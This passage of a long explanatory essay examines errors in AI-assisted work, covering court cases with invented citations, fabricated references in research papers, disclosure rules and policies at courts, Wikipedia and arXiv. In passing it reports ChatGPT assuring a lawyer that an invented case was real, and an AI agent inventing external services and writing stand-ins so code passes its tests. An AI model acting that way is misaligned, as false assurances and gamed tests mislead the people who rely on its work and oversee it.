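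Even the lower figure depends on people's memories. Someone who lost an afternoon to a bad report will remember it better than ten AI-assisted reports that were fine. Recipients also have to guess whether AI was involved, and Akpinar and colleagues found that even experts cannot reliably tell, so some of this workslop may be ordinary bad work by people. The 20-minute difference is even less reliable, because recipients have to estimate how long someone else's task would have taken, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed. BetterUp also sells coaching to companies with this sort of problem. The survey is good evidence that many workers feel they are cleaning up after AI, but not of how much this costs.

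### How colleagues judge one another

404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients of workslop in the survey thought of the colleagues who sent it as "less creative, capable, and reliable" than before. Unlike most participants in the disclosure experiments, these recipients were judging people they worked with.

*Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations* (Norkin and Kirchner, 2025) suggests how employees might preserve that trust. It draws on interviews with nine managers at organisations that use generative AI. The managers tended to trust employees more if they asked questions about an output, understood it and could explain it. They also valued people who took responsibility, were open about their use of AI, provided evidence and followed company policy. Using AI uncritically, in a way that made work for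 others, could reduce the managers' trust.

These managers counted openness in an employee's favour, while the experiments show that disclosure lowers trust. The nine managers may have described the employees they would like to have. But both findings can be true, because a participant in an experiment learns one fact about a stranger, whereas a manager can ask follow-up questions. If the analyst says that AI drafted the page and that he looked up the certificate on Tuesday, his manager learns something about his competence as well as about the tool.

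Managers in the interviews often supervised people more closely when unsure about AI-assisted work. Norkin and Kirchner interpret this as a way of managing uncertainty, not necessarily a sign of distrust. It would help if the manager told the analyst this, since he may otherwise take her request for his sources as distrust.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video) must disclose this. Organisations must also disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

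Under the rule for published text, an organisation does not have to label text that has gone through human review or editorial control, as long as a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper can print an AI-drafted report on a local election without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

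This exemption is sensible in principle, because readers gain more from a responsible editor than from a label, but the article does not specify how thorough the review must be. An editor who skims the report in a minute may miss most of its errors, leaving readers with neither a label nor a careful review.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, so those providers should check the amended Act for their deadline. The proposal did not delay the duty to label published text.

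That duty would not normally cover the supplier briefing, which the firm sends privately to one client. The firm's contract or professional rules may still require disclosure, but otherwise the firm can choose what to tell the client about how the briefing was made.

### Two notes for the briefing

Senders have reasons to keep notes about AI use vague. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports interviews and design exercises in which research authors were unsure which uses of AI to disclose. They often saw disclosure as an honour system because nobody could verify it. One preferred to "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only "if it was substantial". They worried about how readers would react, which is reasonable given the experiments.

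A firm with the same worry might write:

> We used AI to help prepare this briefing, and our team has reviewed it. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

All of this is true. But the firm pays some of the cost of mentioning AI, and the client still doesn't know whether "reviewed" means two hours or two minutes. The client also has to work out which information is important and where to verify it. A more useful note would be:

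> An AI tool drafted this briefing, which contains 50 factual claims. Our analyst checked 12 of them, including the price, and our manager repeated two of those checks. The supplier's safety certificate lapsed last year (certifier's register, Tuesday), so we ask you not to sign until the supplier has renewed it. Nobody has checked the 38 claims marked in the margin. If you tell us that your decision depends on one of them, we will check it before you sign. The last page lists each check, who made it and the source. We take responsibility for the whole briefing.

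The client can check this note against the register, so they do not have to rely entirely on the firm's honesty. The mention of AI matters mostly for the 38 unchecked claims, because the tool may have invented some of them. Once someone has checked the certificate against the register, it hardly matters who wrote the first draft.

The sentence about the 38 claims may well reduce the client's trust in the firm. It also doesn't entitle the firm to leave the checking to the client, so the firm offers in the note to do it. A client who needs the pumps by March can now ask about the delivery time, and the analyst can confirm it with the supplier before anyone signs.

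## How false statements reach finished work

A false statement usually passes several people who could have stopped it before it reaches a client, a court or a journal. Court cases show in unusual detail how this happens, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation and a judge can make the lawyers explain in writing what went wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began when a passenger sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of the passenger's lawyers researched the reply with ChatGPT, which supplied several court decisions that did not exist. Another lawyer signed the reply without reading the decisions, because he trusted his colleague. Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find the decisions.

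The passenger's lawyers could still have withdrawn the cases, but when the judge ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also written. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had said it was. A legal database would have shown him within minutes that it was not. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that Hicks says appeals courts now quote.

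### An AI search answer becomes a precedent

Three years later, an invented case turned up in a decision to prosecute a child. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had charged a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written record of the decision referred three times to the invented case, *R v J*, supposedly from 2024.

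Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes what happened next, using the High Court's judgment and a Guardian report. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the invented case stayed in the record. The CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until October 7, after he had challenged the decision in court. His lawyers looked up *R v J* and found nothing, so the error was caught more than five months late, and by the other side rather than the CPS.

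The Guardian reported that it understood the case had come from an AI summary in an internet search. The judgment does not mention AI, and the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the error shows a weakness in workplace rules about AI. The CPS told the newspaper that its policy keeps AI out of legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. But someone who uses a search engine may not think of this as using AI, and the summary appears above the real sources as if it were one of them.

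The prosecutor said she had meant a different case, *R v JTB*, which the House of Lords decided in 2009. According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record could not be found in that case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the propositions were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. A claim with an invented source can still be true, but nobody knew these claims were true until the judges examined them.

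### A report for the Australian government

In 2025, Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department about the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published it with references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's had caught them. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors, partly because the report cited a book he had never heard of by a law professor at his university.

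In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be reasonable, but it is reassuring only if somebody checked whether each claim with an invented reference was true.

### Real cases, wrongly described

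Other false statements cite a real source. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' brief cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), points out that *Perconti* contains no such idea. It concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Of the four questions for checking an output, the citation passes the first, whether the source exists, but fails the second, whether it supports the claim.

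Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer who signed this brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense the arguments, and gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check. He then filed the brief without reading the cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

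A signature can make an unchecked draft look checked. By signing, the lawyer assured the court that a lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry, but was relying on other people who had missed the errors. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". That rule is strict for a busy office, where partners cannot reread everything. A partner could still check three of the cited cases at random. If a third of the descriptions were wrong, this would reveal at least one error about 70% of the time.

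### What the court counts leave out

Several people count such cases, and their totals measure different things. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had reached 2,334 cases by late November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks adds that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a third count, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

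| Who counted | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 2,334 by November 23, 2026 | Court cases worldwide, with the best coverage in the United States |
| Lee | 100 by October 28, 2026 | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors in the UK, and related false citations |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | At least 25 in 2026 | Published judgments in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools |

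The Bureau's 25 cases include problems other than invented citations. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would bring the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

These counts can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter has 117 so far, after less than eight weeks, and would end at about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools. This is probably right for invented cases, since a system that searches a legal database is less likely to make one up.

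But the number of affected filings that courts notice can fall while the total rises. Suppose judges and opponents noticed half of all affected filings in the first quarter but only a third in the third quarter, because more of the errors misdescribed real cases. The total number of affected filings would then have risen from 924 to 1,128.

The counts also exclude errors that never reached a published decision. The boy's lawyers found *R v J* only because he had challenged the decision to prosecute him and the CPS had to hand over its record. Otherwise, the invented case would probably still be in a file. Lee told the Guardian that the known UK cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", whereas Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Both could be right, because courts receive so many filings that errors could be several times more common than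 the published decisions show and still be rare.

It can also be unclear whether AI was involved. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations enough and could not explain where they came from, but she denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not decide whether anyone had. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway, although its own rules exclude false citations of unknown origin. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. Anyone who quotes the tracker's total is therefore counting this case as an AI incident, although the court did not find that AI was used.

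### Invented references in research papers

Scientific papers allow a better estimate of the rate, because researchers can search millions of reference lists by computer. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large academic databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references fail such a search because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the researchers measured how often references failed before language models were widely used and counted only the increase since then.

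By August 2025, this increase amounted to between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied. In the fourth, SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law, it was 1.9%. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of the growth came from papers in which only a small share of the references were missing. The researchers suggest that AI tools gave authors a mixture of real and invented references, and that the authors accepted some without fully checking them.

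Two later checks caught few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They also followed 2,241 papers from another server, bioRxiv, into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. It is unsurprising that arXiv's moderators missed so many, since they do not set out to audit reference lists. Journal editors and reviewers could open a few references, but it seems that they seldom do, or that they open the wrong ones.

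Estimates of the size of the problem depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, which identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The study found one affected paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 (about 0.2%) in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, report that the share of papers with at least one missing reference rose by at least two percentage points in every collection. Their figure is a statistical excess, so it may include some errors unrelated to AI, while Topaz and colleagues count only confirmed fabrications and so miss those that nobody could prove. Both methods show a steep rise, which is a safer conclusion than either estimate of its size.

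Expertise in language models does not seem to prevent these errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference.

Some references are only partly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, describes one with a real title and the right venue but a list of authors who had nothing to do with the paper. Zhao and colleagues searched for titles, so their method would have counted this reference as genuine. At the largest of the conferences covered, confirmed cases rose from three to 17 in a year, which is still few, and all 17 were in seven publications.

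### How copying hides an error

An error looks better supported each time someone copies it. When a title was missing from the main databases, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar and accepted the reference if several papers had cited the same work. This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting real but obscure publications, but an invented reference would probably also pass once a few authors had copied it from one another.

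The same thing could happen with the supplier's certificate. Suppose the client's buyer copies the 2028 date from the briefing into a purchasing plan. A year later, the analyst asks an AI tool what the firm knows about this supplier, and it finds the date in both the old briefing and the plan. He would probably not check further, because the two documents agree and he has no sign that both dates came from one old page on the supplier's website.

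Errors can go unnoticed in software in a similar way. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' complaints about AI-assisted work, includes one about an AI agent that invented external services and then wrote stand-ins for them. Developers normally use stand-ins to test a program without calling the real service. Here, the program could pass its tests even though the services did not exist.

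### Whether errors degrade an organisation's knowledge

Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College argue that such errors accumulate until a company's own records become unreliable, which they call *knowledge decay*. According to The Next Web's account of their June article, *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026), polished but faulty work passes from one team to the next, and the errors build up in the documents people use to make decisions. People then stop trusting internal documents. OODA Loop's *your ai strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes the two professors as saying that the processes themselves "start to deteriorate".

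Copying alone would not make the records less accurate on average. If 2% of the statements in a firm's files are false and the firm copies every file, 2% are still false. The share rises if rewriting introduces errors, facts go out of date, or new documents are less accurate than old ones, and it falls when people correct the errors they find.

In an invented example, an AI tool rewrites a set of accurate notes 20 times, and each rewrite makes 1% of the correct statements false. If nobody corrects anything, about 18% of the statements will be false at the end. If people find and fix 5% of the false statements after each rewrite, the share will be about 11%. If they fix 20%, it will level off just below 4%. Whether knowledge decays depends on how fast people correct errors compared with how fast new ones appear, and neither rate is known for any of the companies in this debate.

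Some experimental evidence suggests that rewriting adds errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked them to make edits and then undo them. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A model that made no errors would have returned the original ledger. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. For the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was about 3% after two edits and 19% after 20.

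Newer models have since replaced all three, so the 25% is probably out of date. The models also worked without any human review between edits, and few offices put a document through ten rounds of reorganising and restoring. Seventeen of the 19 models did the work almost perfectly on Python code, where a small slip can stop a program from running. Still, the experiment shows that a document can become less accurate even if nobody deliberately adds a false claim to it.

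There is much less evidence from actual organisations. The Next Web notes that Holweg and Davenport draw together existing research without new data, and that nobody has tested the idea in a controlled study. The developers' complaints come from people annoyed enough to post them. However, He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in code quality at the software company that doubled its output with AI. Knowledge decay is a plausible hypothesis, and a firm could easily test it by drawing 100 statements at random from its stored documents each year and checking them against outside sources.

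### Repairing work that has already gone out

Changing only the words that look wrong is the quickest way to repair an error in finished work, but it can leave false statements in place, as the Delaware case shows. The plaintiffs filed their brief on January 22, 2026, and five days later the defendants told the court that it contained invented quotations and false accounts of the law. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted that he had not verified the AI output and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations and left the descriptions of the cases unchanged.

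The day after that, after the defendants objected, he told the court that the cases "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". The cases were real but did not support his arguments, and he would have had to read them to find that out. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500 himself, according to Brinsa, but did not penalize his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients had already won the dispute, so he had not needed the false descriptions.

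A proper repair starts with tracing the false claim back to where it went wrong. Before she decided on a penalty, Will ordered the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, which tools the checkers had used, and whether he had personally read the decisions before he corrected the brief. Most offices could ask the same questions. The answers have to be honest, because they determine where people look for other errors. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who blamed his false quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, without mentioning that he had used AI. If that had been true, there would have been a final version without the false quotations, and no reason to suspect his other work. The Justice Department's investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

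The next step is to recheck other work that came from the same process. After the Delaware lawyer corrected one brief, his opponents found similar problems in another brief his side had filed. One error can greatly raise the chance of others with the same cause. Suppose the analyst took ten claims from the supplier's website. He thinks there is a 5% chance that the site is badly out of date, in which case each claim has a 50% chance of being wrong. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Before he checks any, each claim has about a 3.5% chance of being wrong. If he checks one and finds it wrong, the chance for each of the others rises to about 37%.

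At that rate, even the background remark about the factory move is worth checking if it came from the same site. An error there would cost only $50, but a $10 check that catches nine errors in ten would now save about $16 on average.

The firm also has to tell everyone who received the false claim, including anyone the client passed it on to. In *Mata*, the judge ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each real judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. The Delaware lawyer complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. Prompt notice is also fairer to the people who would otherwise have to trace the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an American case in which the court made the lawyers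 who had filed invented citations, and their firms, pay for the hours the other side had spent finding them.

Correcting the substance is the hardest step, because people tend to keep the claim and look for a better source. The English prosecutor replaced an invented case with a real one, but the boy's lawyers said that the real case did not contain her propositions. Rudge noticed that Deloitte's corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. It is better to remove the source, treat the claim as unverified, and look for evidence for and against it. Sometimes the claim holds up, as the prosecutor's did.

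Langham (2026) describes a more thorough correction in another American case. The lawyers withdrew the descriptions of the cases as well as the false quotations, apologised to the court and their opponents, and disclosed that they had prepared the document with AI and had not checked it. Their firm now requires a copy of the court's opinion for every quotation, which will stop invented quotations but not false descriptions.

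If the supplier briefing had gone out with the wrong date, the firm would have had to tell the client that the certificate had lapsed and withdraw its advice to sign. It would also have had to ask who else had the briefing, so that the buyer could take the date out of the purchasing plan. Adding "according to the supplier's website" after "valid until 2028" would have made the sentence true, but the client would still have bought pumps that it could not legally use.

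## Setting shared rules for AI-assisted work

A client can look up one certificate, but it can't check every report, legal argument and encyclopedia article it depends on. At some point it has to rely on a rule, such as that lawyers read the cases they cite, or that its consulting firm looks up certificates in the register. Such a rule lets people use work they cannot judge, as long as someone catches violations.

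### Trusting the system around the output

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) conclude that the public trusts or distrusts AI as an institution, by which they mean the whole system of rules and enforcement around it. Most people do not choose the AI that affects them, and they meet too many systems to form a view of each one. Someone who applies for a loan, for example, may not know that software scored the application and, without technical knowledge, could not judge the software anyway.

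In medicine, a patient who sees a white coat infers that the wearer has trained, follows a code of conduct and answers to a regulator. If the regulator never punished anyone, the code would lose its force and patients could infer much less from the coat. For AI, Knowles and Richards want developers to document their systems in a standard form, so that outside auditors with legal powers can examine them. The public would not need to read the documents. Knowles and Richards even suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves.

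The main objection is that people may trust the appearance of authority when no regulator backs it. Knowles and Richards share this worry. They warn that companies could use documentation to "whitewash" AI, and they expect large numbers of self-certifications to damage trust.

Enforcement can make a label more informative. Suppose half of all consulting firms review their briefings carefully, and 90% of both careful and careless firms print "reviewed" on the cover. A client learns nothing from the word, because the chance that a briefing labeled "reviewed" was carefully reviewed is still 50%. If outside inspections cut the share of careless firms that use the word to 10%, that chance rises to 90%.

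Knowles and Richards offer a theory but no data on whether stricter enforcement increases trust, and they wrote before ChatGPT existed. AI companies also provide little basis for such trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) argue that these companies market AI as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures, which leaves users to verify the output. Many of the rules that affect daily work therefore come from employers, courts and publishers.

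### How large companies decide where AI is acceptable

An MIT working group studied how companies make these decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that the group interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, and held events with representatives of more than 50.

One large insurer, which the researchers call Lambda, had two procedures for using AI. Employees could use an internal chatbot for almost anything after a ten-minute tutorial on using it securely, and thousands did. Uses that would affect key tasks went to a "responsible AI committee", which considered financial impact, regulations and the company's principles. The company's AI team received more than 300 proposals in 2023, and around 30 became live applications.

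The committee accepted one proposal in ten, but it was approving kinds of work rather than individual outputs, and an approved use can still produce a wrong date. There was even less control over the chatbot. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for working out what such open-ended chatbot use was worth to the business.

Many of the uses Armstrong and Shah describe depend on a person who can tell whether the output is right. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb uses AI to help draft applications for new drug approvals. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could not do this work with the tool alone, because it takes experience to judge whether a draft is reliable and to correct it. Doctors likewise review notes that software has written from recordings of appointments they attended.

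Another company, Zeta, reduced the amount of text that needed checking. It used a language model to summarise and sort customers' questions, and an older kind of program to send everyone in the same category the same prepared answer. Zeta chose this design because it could not predict what the model would write. If there were, say, 40 prepared answers, an expert could check all of them once and then check only a sample of the sorting. Had the model written 10,000 separate replies instead, each could contain its own error.

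Companies with disorganised records did worse. Some tried to use AI to extract information from the records, but Armstrong and Shah found no evidence that this had worked. One difficulty was that the companies had no reliable data to compare the answers with.

The researchers also describe a moral hazard, in which one person takes a risk and others bear the consequences. An employee can use AI to produce impressive work that contains errors, and colleagues are unlikely to trace the errors back to their source. Armstrong and Shah suggest random checks, like extra screenings at airports, and rewards for employees who stay vigilant. Murray's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, a summary for MIT Sloan, reports that the researchers also make employers responsible for helping workers learn which outputs deserve confidence.

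This advice is sensible, but the study did not test it. The researchers did not measure how many errors each company's rules let through, and they often interviewed managers instead of the people doing the work.

### Comparing rules by who does the checking

Courts, Wikipedia and the research server arXiv have had to make rules for people they do not employ. The table compares five of these rules.

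| Rule | Who checks | Who bears most of the cost | Penalty | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English lawyers must verify AI research | The lawyer, then opponents and judges | Lawyers and clients, or opponents if the lawyer fails | From public criticism to prosecution | Weak, since false citations continue |
| Some courts require a certificate about AI use | The lawyer | The lawyer | As for other false statements to a court | Very little either way |
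| Wikipedia restricts AI-written text | Volunteer editors | The same volunteers | Deletion, or a block on the account | Hard to measure |
| arXiv suspends authors for unchecked AI text | Authors, then software, moderators and readers | Authors and moderators | One-year suspension | Too early to tell |
| arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month | Nobody has to check the content | Authors with more than two papers | Further papers have to wait | Total submissions rose in the first month |

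### Lawyers' duty to verify

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English decision on lawyers' use of AI, the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The judges listed suitable sources, including the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work or an internet search.

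The judges said where to look, which is more helpful than a general notice like "please verify important information". In *Ayinde*, a barrister wrote that a law "requires" councils to house certain people while they wait for a review. The word in the Act is "may", as anyone could have seen by opening the government's database.

The duty also applies even when no one can prove that a lawyer used AI. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the judge could not determine whether AI had produced five fictitious citations, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs. The team had called the citations "minor citation errors".

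Penalties can be much heavier. A lawyer who puts false material before a court may be in contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, but only if the lawyer knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. For careless lawyers, the likely penalties are costs orders and referral to a regulator. The High Court said public criticism alone would rarely be enough. It would also consider whether the lawyer had given an immediate, full and truthful explanation, which gives lawyers a reason to admit errors early.

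The judges also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that courts would ask about these in future cases. This puts some of the responsibility on people who control training and deadlines.

There is little sign that a written duty is enough. The Bar Council had warned barristers about invented material in January 2024, and the High Court remarked that there was plenty of guidance. Yet ten months after *Ayinde*, the Crown Prosecution Service's prosecutor relied on the invented case *R v J*. Such failures show that the public still depends partly on opponents to look up citations, and a costs order can repay opponents only for the errors they find. The failures don't show that the duty had no effect, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

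Some courts want lawyers to make a separate promise about their use of AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against a reliable legal source. The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, proposed a similar certificate but decided against it in 2024. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but lawyers already vouch for a brief by signing it, and the Delaware lawyer signed his without reading the cases.

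In early 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on requiring declarations about AI use more selectively. Lawyers would not have to make a declaration for legal arguments if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. For witness statements prepared for trial, they would have to declare that nobody had used AI to generate the content. This distinction makes sense because the other side can look up the cases cited in an argument but can't look up what a witness remembers.

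### Wikipedia's restrictions

The English-language Wikipedia restricts the text itself because it cannot fine its contributors or report them to a regulator, and many are anonymous. Editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as translation and light copy-editing of their own writing. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it clearly contains AI text that nobody reviewed. Typical signs are invented references and leftover chatbot remarks meant for the user.

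Quick deletion saves volunteers a lot of work. Someone can generate an article in a minute, while checking its references may take an hour. If one invented reference is enough to delete the page, nobody has to check the rest.

This catches only careless users, though. Someone can delete the chatbot's remarks and the dead references but leave the false claims in place. Editors may also mistake a person's writing for AI text. And the restriction excludes some accurate, well-sourced paragraphs because someone used AI to write them, though that loss is probably reasonable for an encyclopedia whose checkers are unpaid.

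### Suspensions and limits at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latest figure comes with almost 9,000 requests for support, about one for every four or five papers, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Volunteers do the moderating.

arXiv punishes authors who have plainly not checked their work. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the year, some authors must get their papers through peer review elsewhere before posting them on arXiv, which typically lifts this condition after three papers.

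Experts quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce such a ban at this scale. Zhao and colleagues' work supports this doubt, since they estimate that most invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the crackdown. But even weak enforcement can deter frequent offenders. If arXiv noticed only one such paper in ten, an author who posted two a month would have about a 92% chance of being suspended within a year, compared with 10% for an author who posted one a year.

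The evidence that leads to suspension mostly concerns whether a cited source exists. Citing a real paper that does not support the claim will rarely count as incontrovertible evidence. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools do not stay useful for long because AI tools change and users adapt.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv added a simpler rule that limits each submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

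One month is weak evidence that the limit failed. October may be a busier month than September, and the total might have been higher without the limit. The limit also does not restrict how many people submit, and 21,076 people submitting two papers each could account for October's total. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. A group of five could post ten papers a month.

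Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to the time its volunteers have. The limit forces a researcher with three sound papers to hold one back but lets someone else post two careless ones. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to check before submitting but makes a mistaken rejection more harmful. These are fair objections to a permanent limit, but a temporary one is easier to defend, because moderators can read only so many papers and counting them takes much less work than reading them.

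To find out whether the limit works, arXiv should look at more than the total. It could examine a random sample of papers from before and after October 1, count the invented references, and compare how much time moderators spent on each paper.

Other restrictions leave more of the checking to people outside the server's own team. arXiv now accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review, and The Decoder reports that it may extend this rule to other fields. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an established author in their field to endorse them (Library Learning Space, 2026). SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). The pause reduced the moderators' workload, but they can tell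 little from a paper's subject about whether its author checked it.

### People without an organisation behind them

Lambda had a data science team and a committee to review proposals, but a two-person firm has neither. The person who drafts a document there is often the only one who could review it. *Ayinde* itself involved a law centre and, in New Law Journal's words, "a very junior barrister".

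A small firm can avoid some of this difficulty by using AI only on subjects it knows, as the trainer in the power industry did. For a high-stakes document, it could exchange reviews with another small firm, if the client lets it share the information.

People who represent themselves in court are in a harder position because they have no managing partner to train them or professional regulator to guide them. They account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database of AI-invented material. They can often find out whether a case exists and read it, because the government's legislation database and the National Archives' judgments are free. But without legal training, they may not be able to tell whether the case supports their argument.

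Courts could automatically look up every citation in a document when it arrives and tell the person who filed it which ones they cannot find. This would probably help more than requiring another certificate, because a person who believes the chatbot will sign the certificate sincerely. The check would not catch real cases that the person had misunderstood, so they would still need a lawyer or an advice service for those.

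New researchers may also lack support. Someone outside a university may have a sound paper but not know any established arXiv author who could endorse it.

### Rules for the briefing team

The firm in the supplier example does not need a committee. Its rules can fit on one page:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | AI may draft text and summarise documents that we supply. It may not decide what we recommend, or write about a subject that nobody on the team can judge. Summaries in search results count as AI. |
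| Required checks | The analyst checks every claim where an error could cost the client more than $500, using a source independent of the draft. He looks up certificates in the certifier's register. He also checks two of the remaining claims, chosen at random. The manager has two hours for her review and can stop the briefing. |
| Signatory | A named partner answers to the client for the whole briefing. The analyst and manager sign only for the checks they made. |
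| Record | For each check, we note the claim, source, date, result and who made it, and save a copy of the source. We mark every other claim "unchecked". |
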